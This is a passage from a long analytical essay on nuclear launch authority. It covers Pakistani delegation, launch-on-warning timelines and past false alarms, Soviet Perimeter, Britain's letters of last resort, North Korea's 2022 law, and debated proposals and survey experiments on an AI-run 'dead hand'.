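Many outside analysts expect Pakistan to delegate some authority over these weapons in a war, for reasons familiar to NATO officers. The launchers would have to move from their garrisons to within range of the border, with warheads nearby or already fitted. Indian aircraft would hunt for them, and Indian strikes or jamming could cut their links to headquarters. If Pakistan's government feared losing the missiles, it could send out the codes early or give commanders conditional permission to fire. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control,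 told Congress in 2016 that battlefield nuclear weapons could not be kept as secure once they were in the field.

Pakistan probably has less need than NATO to delegate to save time. The Nasr has three times the range of NATO's nuclear shells. At the 15 miles a day assumed above, tanks would need about two and a half days to cover 37 miles, compared with 19 hours for 12 miles. Pakistan's leaders also have no allies to persuade, and their headquarters is at most a few hundred miles from the likely battlefields, so they could probably decide much faster than NATO. Air attack and broken communications are the stronger reasons to expect delegation, because they could disable a launcher or isolate its crew in the first hours of a war.

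### The conflict of May 2025

On May 7, 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. On May 10 India attacked several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. That morning the Pakistani military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defense minister, Khawaja Asif, then said that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. A ceasefire began later that day.

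The reasons for the announcement and the denial are not on record. The announcement may have been meant to send India a signal and get Washington to intervene, and the denial may have been meant to calm everyone down. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, Pakistan's most senior officer at the time, told Reuters later that month that neither side had moved toward using nuclear weapons.

Indian tanks never crossed the border, so the conflict did not test the Nasr or the question of whether to delegate authority to fire it. It showed that two nuclear-armed states could exchange missile strikes deep inside each other's territory without nuclear use, and that Pakistan could respond with conventional rockets. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional missiles, which could give its leaders more options before they considered using a nuclear weapon. The strike on Nur Khan was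 less reassuring. India may have chosen the base for its role in air operations, but officers at the nearby nuclear headquarters could not have been sure of that while the missiles were landing.

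## False attack warnings and the president's few minutes

The Pakistani officers near Nur Khan knew that real missiles were landing. An American president who is told that Russia has fired its missiles may have to decide whether to retaliate before any have landed, relying on sensors and computers that have been wrong before. Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. The alternative, riding out the attack, means waiting until it has landed before deciding how to respond.

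The pressure to fire early comes mostly from the land-based missiles, because Russia knows where their silos are and the United States cannot move them. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false, and submarines at sea are very hard to find, so neither needs a nuclear decision within minutes.

American officials argued about launch on warning for decades. A witness cited by the National Security Archive (2019) recalled McNamara telling an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president. Launch on warning became practical in the early 1970s, with satellites that could detect a missile's hot exhaust within about a minute of liftoff. In 1978 Pentagon analysts accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The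 war plan that took effect on October 1, 1979, still included a "launch under attack" option, which the Joint Chiefs defined the same way as launch on warning. Reagan later directed the United States not to rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but to keep Soviet planners unsure of what it would do. According to Blair, President Obama's 2013 guidance told the Pentagon to rely on the option less but keep it available.

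### A 30-minute flight and a 15-minute one

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timeline for an attack by Russian land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A satellite detects the missiles within a minute, and warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | 4 |
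| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and dial in the advisers they can reach | 5 |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options and recommends one | 1 |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 | 7 |
| 17–18 | The president gives the order and proves his identity | 1 |
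| 18–20 | The Pentagon's command center writes the order and sends it to the crews | 2 |
| 20–22 | The crews check the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signal | 2 |
| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos | 5 |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

The steps before the president starts to deliberate take 10 minutes, and the steps after he decides take another 10. That leaves him 10 minutes to decide if the first warhead lands at minute 30, or seven if it lands at minute 27. Waiting for radars to confirm the satellite warning might leave him only two of those seven minutes. The submarines would not start firing until minute 35 at the earliest, after the first explosions, so only the missiles in silos require him to decide this quickly.

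Missiles fired from a submarine off the American coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The fixed steps take 20 minutes, including five for the American missiles to leave their silos. Even with a 15-minute flight, the steps would take five minutes too long, without counting any time for the president to decide. If the United States accepted that some of its missiles would still be in their silos when the warheads landed, it could leave out the five minutes for getting them out. The fixed steps would then take 15 minutes, which still leaves the president no time.

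An attacker could also combine the two, sending a submarine's missiles at Washington and slower missiles from Russia at the silos. The president would then only need to send his order before the first warhead killed him. His briefing would end at minute 10 and sending the order would take three minutes, so he would have two minutes to decide if the submarine's missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, and none if they took 13.

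Officers could save time by skipping steps. Blair notes that the head of Strategic Command might call the president's cell phone. If the call reached the president in one minute instead of five, he would gain four minutes, though he would probably be without his advisers. But Pentagon officials who studied the problem in 1981 found that the first Soviet submarine missiles could hit American command and communications sites 3.5 minutes after breaking the surface, and that no combination of equipment and procedures could get a launch order out in that time. Cruise missiles fired from near the coast might arrive without warning.

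### A chilling phone call

Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that warning systems had produced seven false alarms since 1960. In every case, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, had reported no confidence in the warning.

A worse false warning came at four in the morning on October 3, 1979, when the Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, the military aide to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a conference call. Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered a more urgent call that would have included Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and General David Jones, the chairman of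 the Joint Chiefs, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. He wrote that the White House could have put Carter on the line instantly, but Carter would have had "only the uncertain data on which no confident decision could have ..." The launch-under-attack option had been in the war plan for two days. Odom wanted it removed, partly because he did not think the warning systems were good enough to show that the missile silos were under attack.

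Odom also mentioned a radar that had reported an object with high confidence a few weeks earlier. The object was real, but it was something falling out of orbit. Even when a sensor works correctly, officers may still have to determine whether it has detected a weapon.

### November 9, 1979

Five weeks after Odom's call, American warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that this looked like a full-scale attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, and could not easily be dismissed as a local glitch. It looked realistic because it came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers and which had got into the live warning display.

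Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but not received the money.

The fullest account of how officers recognized the mistake is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at both places saw that the direct data did not match NORAD's. For example, NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites had not detected any launches either.

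The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that would have brought in the president and the secretary of defense. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes from the first alarm to establish that the threat was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to conclude that no attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different judgments. Eight minutes would have been close to the start of the president's briefing in Blair's timeline.

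Blair writes that the crews took eight minutes to assess the two scariest false alarms, and that their superiors fired them on the spot for missing the three-minute deadline. If so, the next crew had reason to decide faster, even though more checking had exposed the alarms as false.

Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had reason to reassure Carter, but he wrote within days of the event and had access to the people involved.

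The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that, according to reports, nobody had told Carter or Brown about it at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, was more sympathetic, writing that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

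Brezhnev had a point about control, whatever his motives. Leaving Carter out was right, and it spared him a decision based on false data. But it meant that officers had judged whether the elected president had a decision to make. Launch on warning depends on officers making that judgment correctly within a few minutes every time.

The best-known story about the 1979 alarm may actually describe the alarm of June 3, 1980. In a memoir, the former White House official Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviets had launched 250 missiles, then called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and both the National Security Archive and Inter Press Service date it to November 9, 1979. But the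 numbers fit the 1980 alarm better. That one did come in the early morning, with displays of 200 and then 2,020 missiles, and Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored the call that night and found it "eerie". Gates attributed the alarm to an exercise tape, which was the cause in 1979, so he or Brzezinski may have combined the two events.

### The faulty computer of June 1980

NORAD's equipment produced three more false alarms within ten days in 1980. Brown explained them to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A small computer at NORAD prepared the warning messages that went to other command centers. When no missiles were flying, the messages should have contained only zeros, but the computer began inserting random 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles.

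The first alarm, on May 28, lasted six seconds. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and a screen at the Pentagon's backup command center showed 9,000. Officers saw at once that something was wrong with the display and took no further action.

On June 3, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, a routine precaution it took even when the data were ambiguous. After six minutes, the command's screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed none until minute 12, when 200 appeared, soon followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

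Officers at the Pentagon convened a conference and then raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference. NORAD reported that the country was not under attack, because no radar or satellite had produced anything that could explain the displays. Pacific Command sent up its airborne command post anyway. The conference ended after 32 minutes, and the bomber alert ended a minute later.

Brown wrote that the duty officers had thought from the start that the alarm was probably false, because their screens also showed that the sensors were detecting nothing. Even so, closing the incident took longer than a Soviet missile would have needed to reach the United States. A president who insisted on resolving every contradiction first could not have launched on warning.

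Technicians installed a program to catch the error, but it failed when the 2s came back on June 6. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the warning, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. NORAD switched to a backup computer, and the command centers opened permanent voice lines so they could quickly compare what they were seeing. Investigators later blamed a 46-cent chip, although they could not get it to fail again.

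Brown was more worried than he had been in November. He called the situation "very serious" and said he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. He remained confident that human judgment would prevent anything irreversible.

The peacetime record supports him. In both years officers caught the error by comparing a computer's output with independent sensors, and no alarm reached Carter. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a serious confrontation, or if the Soviets had happened to be testing missiles at the time. A milder coincidence of this kind occurred in March 1980. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reports that real Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands set off a threat assessment conference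 because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that a handful of missiles were on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He could not launch anything himself. Popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but it is disputed what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack.

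Soviet plans are poorly documented. The National Security Archive cites Blair's view that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. It also cites an article by Pavel Podvig, an expert on Soviet nuclear forces, who argues that the Soviet Union never had a launch-on-warning posture. If Podvig is right, a mistake by Petrov would have badly frightened Soviet leaders but would probably not have led to a launch before it became clear that no missiles were coming.

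The alarm of January 25, 1995, went further up the chain of command, reaching President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Russian radar operators had detected a Norwegian research rocket and feared that it might be a missile from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached them. Some writers treat this as the closest any leader has come to launching by mistake. Skeptics doubt that Yeltsin seriously considered launching, since there was only one rocket, it was not heading for Russia, and relations with the United States were fairly good. The incident shows that a false warning can reach a president, but it is weaker evidence that this one nearly started a war.

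### How the procedure can push a president toward launching

General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s, saw a danger in the launch system itself as well as in bad data. Official policy was that the United States could absorb a first wave of attacks and then retaliate. Butler said the military had never accepted this at the operational level, and had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Blair, who quotes him, makes much the same argument.

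Blair attributes the bias toward launching to ordinary features of the procedure. The officer who briefs the president on the prepared options also recommends one. Advisers who might object sometimes fail to join the call in time, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Military leaders see waiting as a disaster because the attack may destroy the missiles in their silos and the means of ordering a response. A president can legally refuse to launch, but he would have only minutes to reject a prepared plan recommended by the people who know most about it.

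Presidents have disliked the arrangement too. Reagan was appalled at having six minutes to decide, and Obama thought it was crazy to make anyone decide so quickly on incomplete information. Their reactions slightly weaken Butler's argument, because a president who already distrusts the procedure may be harder to pressure.

As evidence, Blair reports that people standing in for the president in exercises still complained in 2020 that the procedure "jams" them into deciding too early. He also says that Carter, taking part in an exercise himself, answered a simulated limited Soviet strike with an enormous one, which all but guaranteed that the Soviets would fire everything they had held back. Blair heard this from a retired general who said he had stood next to Carter at the time.

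The complaints support Butler fairly directly, but Blair does not say how many stand-ins complained or how many chose to launch. The Carter story shows a different problem. The general remembered Carter as angry. The exercise simulated a real attack, so better warning data would not have helped him, though more time might have.

Experiments could test the claim more systematically. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt have used virtual reality to put participants in the president's place. Participants can experience the deadline and hear advisers speak, but they know that no missiles are coming and nobody will die, and they don't know the advisers as a president would. These experiments are therefore better suited to comparing procedures, such as briefings with and without a recommendation, than to predicting how often presidents would launch.

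### The defense of prompt launch

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time. The House first wanted it to cover reducing the role of launch under attack, but the Senate would agree only to a broader question. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, conducted the study. For *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 experts and held a workshop and two tabletop exercises. They concluded that the United States should keep the ability to launch within minutes.

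Their main argument is about deterrence. If Russia were confident that it could destroy the American land-based missiles in their silos, along with the bomber and submarine bases, it might hope to leave the United States with so few weapons that the president would give in. Russia cannot be confident of that if the missiles may be launched before its warheads arrive. It also cannot count on controlling what follows, because a president with minutes to decide might respond with hundreds of weapons.

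Blair objected strongly to the last point, which he read as treating a president's rash decision as an asset. The idea dates back at least to 1975, when Brent Scowcroft, then the national security adviser, told a White House meeting that it was "not to our disadvantage" to appear irrational to the Soviets on this subject. Appearing irrational may well deter an attack, but if deterrence fails or the attack is imaginary, the United States faces the consequences of the rash decision.

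Chambers and colleagues consider a launch on false warning extremely unlikely. Officers had recognized every past false warning as false before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, must also confirm a warning, and analysts consider the international situation. Even a president who received a mistaken assessment would have little reason to launch unless it showed a massive attack, since a small one would leave hundreds of land-based missiles and the submarines intact.

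The check against the international situation is the weakest of these safeguards, because it helps least in a crisis. The all-out Soviet attack displayed in November 1979 was implausible because nothing had led up to it, but the same display in the middle of a war would have looked like a plausible escalation. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and no dove, said in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. Newer missiles that change direction in flight also make warnings harder to interpret. Blair writes that officers notified Presidents George W. Bush and Obama of ambiguous launches several times, and that this never happened during the Cold War.

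The two halves of the defense are also in some tension. The threat to launch within minutes has to be believable to deter Russia, but the reassurance about accidents rests partly on how rarely a president would have reason to carry it out. The positions are compatible, since even a small chance of a prompt launch may deter. But the survival of the submarines makes a prompt launch less necessary, and so makes the option less valuable. Chambers and colleagues themselves think Russia almost certainly could not destroy most of the American force unless it became much better at finding submarines.

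They do not deny that haste is dangerous, but they worry more about a president misjudging a real attack than about a false alarm. In their view, a president who waits too long and loses the chance to prevent further strikes has also miscalculated. They report that officers have made the scripts for emergency conferences "more conversational and less interrogative", and they recommend that the procedure not pressure a president to decide. Both the change and the recommendation suggest that Butler's complaint had some basis.

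### Consent, delay and an end to launch on warning

The proposed reforms address different dangers, and some would make other dangers worse. The second signature that Senator Udall asked about in 2017 would restrain a reckless president but help much less with a false alarm, because the second person would probably see the same screens and hear the same briefing. It would also take time. If finding that person and getting an answer took two minutes, a president facing a 30-minute attack would have five minutes to deliberate instead of seven, and one facing the combined attack described above would have none. This delay is a practical concern, because Blair observed that advisers sometimes miss the call altogether. Most of the problem would go away if the rule covered only a first strike, when no missiles are on their way and there is usually time to find a second person.

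More time could help the president avoid retaliating hastily, whether or not the attack is real. But Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time limits how much warning is possible. They put more hope in training the president's advisers, few of whom have practiced for such a decision, and in reducing what the president would lose by waiting. For example, land-based missiles would be harder to destroy if they were on mobile launchers, an option the Obama administration considered and rejected.

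Ending launch on warning is the most direct protection against a false alarm. If the president must wait until warheads have landed before retaliating, a false warning from a faulty chip cannot start a war. Waiting would also remove the deadline that Butler thought was driving presidents to launch. It would not restrain a president who wanted to strike first, so Blair also wanted to give up the first use of nuclear weapons.

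A promise not to launch on warning would be easy to break in a crisis if the missiles remained ready to fire. Some reformers would therefore alter the missiles physically so that launching them took hours or longer, which would also slow down a reckless president. The government's 2010 review of nuclear policy rejected the idea because, in a crisis, both sides might race to make their missiles ready again, and the side ahead would have a reason to attack before the other finished. Chambers and colleagues agree. The objection is serious for missiles in silos, but it hardly applies to submarines at sea, which could still retaliate while the land-based missiles were being made ready.

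Riding out an attack also requires someone who can order retaliation afterwards, so Blair's proposal included a sturdier command system. Without that or a return to predelegation, the pressure to fire early would come back whatever the official policy was.

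## Arrangements for the death of the leadership in Russia, Britain and North Korea

A nuclear attack may kill a state's leader before anyone orders retaliation. For decades, American presidents dealt with this risk by authorizing generals in advance to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a command system that could send launch orders to missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. British prime ministers write sealed letters to submarine commanders with instructions for this situation. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that threatens an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system.

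### How Perimeter worked

Virtually all the Soviet officials interviewed for one study had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the Soviet procedure, which began while the leaders were still alive. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, a duty officer would set up a call that probably included the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear briefcases. This opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The general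 secretary almost certainly lacked the sole authority that an American president has.

If the leaders survived, they could wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and then decide whether to retaliate. The preliminary command also allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch without them, but only if it confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for detecting the explosions. If the conditions were met, launch authority passed to a fairly junior official in a protected bunker.

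A buried antenna would then send the launch order and unlock codes to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, according to Blair (1993) in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. These rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting the order directly to the missiles below, which would fire without help from their crews. The Soviets tested this part of the system on November 13, 1984. A command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches but at first saw nothing unusual.

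Perimeter bypassed the silo crews, who might otherwise have refused to fire, so the people in the bunker would have been the last who could stop a launch.

### How automatic it was

Blair thought the people in the bunker had almost nothing to decide. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated." Podvig thinks someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. He cites Soviet documents about a proposal discussed in the 1980s to let the system launch by itself during a period of high tension and to warn the enemy that it was switched on. The documents show that the idea did not win enough support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way.

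Podvig's documents are better evidence than interviews on whether the Soviets ever used a fully automatic mode, but he says it is unknown how much freedom the operators had. The 1984 test does not show this, because the General Staff started the exercise itself and nobody in the bunker had to judge whether Moscow had been destroyed. The two accounts may also differ less than they appear to. A crew trained to follow a checklist once the conditions were met would count as a human in the loop, but would have had little information on which to base a refusal.

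Perimeter's designers claimed that it let Soviet leaders wait instead of firing on warning. A leader who suspected a false alarm could send the preliminary command and do nothing more. The reserve post could not order a launch unless warheads exploded, so a false alarm would not lead to one, but a real attack would bring retaliation even if the leader died. Supporters of predelegation make much the same argument.

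The claim is plausible, but Perimeter probably contributed little to Soviet restraint. According to Podvig, Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it in the late 1960s, before Perimeter existed. They were confident that many of their missiles would survive an attack, and their radars would have detected one too late to leave much time to decide.

The system also created a risk of mistaken launch. Because the preliminary command was not a launch order, leaders might have sent it fairly readily in a crisis. After that, a single accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure could have looked to the reserve post like an attack that had killed the leadership. Soviet engineers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but no public evidence shows that they achieved this.

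Perimeter apparently still exists. General Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of Russia's missile forces, told the weekly *Zvezda* that it was functioning and had even improved, according to a translation by the blog Russian Defense Policy. He added that by the time it activated, Russia would have few missiles left to launch. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* points out that it is not clear what he meant by "functioning" or "improved."

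A Soviet document cited by Podvig assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia's published nuclear doctrine has explicitly allowed launch on warning since 2020. If Russia really planned to rely on launch on warning, Perimeter would be less important. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedure has not changed.

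### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions for what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. Forces News, a British military news service, reports that each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe.

Published accounts of the British prime minister's letters of last resort usually list four possible instructions to submarine commanders: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or place the submarine under American or Australian command. The list is unofficial. When Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in July 2026, a journalist asked the Ministry of Defence for documents showing whether these were the options. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026)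 reports that the ministry had none and said it does not keep the letters once new ones replace them. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, is the only former prime minister who has discussed his choice, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*. He favored retaliation, reluctantly and as a last resort.

Before opening the letter, the commander has to decide whether Britain has been destroyed. The most famous test, according to Naval Gazing (2026), a naval history blog, is whether the submarine can still pick up BBC Radio 4 on long wave. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* mentions a rumored waiting period of a few days. Under the Radio 4 test, silence counts as evidence of an attack, as it did under Eisenhower's instructions to his Atlantic commander. But the commander of a hidden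 submarine can spend days looking for more evidence, which a general with bombers approaching could not do.

The letter determines how much else the commander must decide. If it tells him to retaliate, the prime minister has already made the main choice, though without knowing who would attack, why, or whether the attack would be an accident. If it tells him to use his own judgment, he alone decides whether to kill perhaps millions of people on behalf of a government that no longer exists. If it tells him to put himself under American command, the decision passes to the US president, whom British voters did not elect.

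The instruction may not come from the current prime minister, because nobody can replace a letter while the submarine is on patrol. According to Naval Gazing, Tony Blair was irritated in 1997 that one submarine had left port with a letter from John Major, whom he had just defeated.

For the letters to work, the crew must be able to fire without receiving a code from London. They could presumably also do so before a war, so Britain depends heavily on their discipline. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), an essay on a British defense blog, calls the letters "arguably far less important than people perhaps assume." They would matter only after every other means of command had failed. But because of them, an attacker can't be confident that killing the prime minister would prevent retaliation, even if nobody acts on a warning.

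### North Korea's law of 2022

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law that gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, "monolithic command" over its nuclear forces. Under the law, if hostile forces endanger the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning against a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership. South Korea and the United States have simulated such a strike in joint exercises.

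The word "automatically" could mean that a machine would launch the missiles, but it could also describe officers following standing orders (predelegation) or a successor taking over (devolution). The analyst Ankit Panda, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought a senior official might be designated to authorize strikes if Kim were killed. The law also set up an organization to assist Kim with nuclear decisions, but its role is likely to be "very nominal," according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, an analysis for a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists.

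The North Korean wording is equally vague about what would trigger a strike. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, and a British commander looks for signs that his country has been destroyed. The North Korean clause requires only that an attack place the command system "in danger." It does not require the attack to be nuclear or Kim to be dead, so a conventional air raid on a command bunker might be enough, and perhaps a cyberattack too. It also does not specify who would judge the danger.

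This vagueness may help deter an attack, since American and South Korean planners have to consider the worst interpretation. But the vagueness would be much more dangerous once a war had started. A North Korean officer who lost contact with Pyongyang during conventional bombing could reasonably believe that the clause applied. Analysts quoted in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* (2022) warned that if Kim delegated authority to lower commanders in a crisis, a catastrophic miscalculation would be more likely. According to the text quoted by We Are The Mighty, the planned targets include the enemy's command, and destroying it could leave nobody able to stop the war.

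### A proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed going further than the Soviets had. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested that the president decide beforehand how to answer various attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, work out which response applied and direct it.

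Lowther and McGiffin listed three alternatives to an AI system. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as land-based missiles moved by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the AI system than their title suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea", that a system could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as a program learns from repeated games of Go, and that their main concern was to get the shortage of response time addressed.

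Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the problem had not become much worse. He pointed out that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives the president more time. The threat from cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington is real but decades old. In any case, American missile submarines at sea would survive.

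O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle the unreliable information available in a war. A Go program has the exact position of every piece, whereas an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. A system that treated every gap in the data as an attack would be dangerous, but one that ignored the gaps might be no better than a person at recognizing a real attack. He wanted AI to help people decide, and suggested simpler protections such as mobile command posts, in-flight refueling for the president's plane, or letters of last resort.

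In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) answered some of this criticism with a more detailed design. Soon after an election, the president would go through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president which earlier choice best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary so. It would then match any attack to the closest scenario and authorize the response the president had chosen for it.

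The manual mode has considerable merit because presidents rarely practice for this decision. The automatic mode is harder to defend. Lowther and McGiffin write that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, but judging which scenario is under way is a large part of the decision, and under predelegation a general makes that judgment. Their system could also respond to incoming missiles while the president was alive and able to speak, whereas Perimeter waited until nuclear weapons had exploded and the leaders were out of contact.

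To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not. This works well only if the algorithms fail for different reasons. If three algorithms each misread one case in a hundred, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases if their errors are independent, but once in a hundred if the same bad data causes all the errors. Algorithms reading only the test data behind the false alarm of November 1979 might well have agreed that an attack was under way. The more important safeguard is the existing rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack, which Lowther and McGiffin would keep.

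### Whether automated threats are more believable

Perimeter and the American proposal were meant to guarantee retaliation. An aggressor could also use automation to support an otherwise unbelievable threat. Using nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state would be close to suicide, so a leader who threatens it may be assumed to be bluffing. The threat may become more credible if he hands the decision to a computer that would act regardless of the consequences. Political scientists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

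Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether Britain should take part despite the threat.

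In the first experiment, each participant read about only one of the two explicit threats, and a sentence in the text stressed that the final decision would be made by Putin or by a computer, depending on the version. The second experiment left out that sentence, which made the difference between the versions less stark. In the third, members of Parliament read both versions in random order, with the milder wording.

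| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it make people less willing to defy Putin? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

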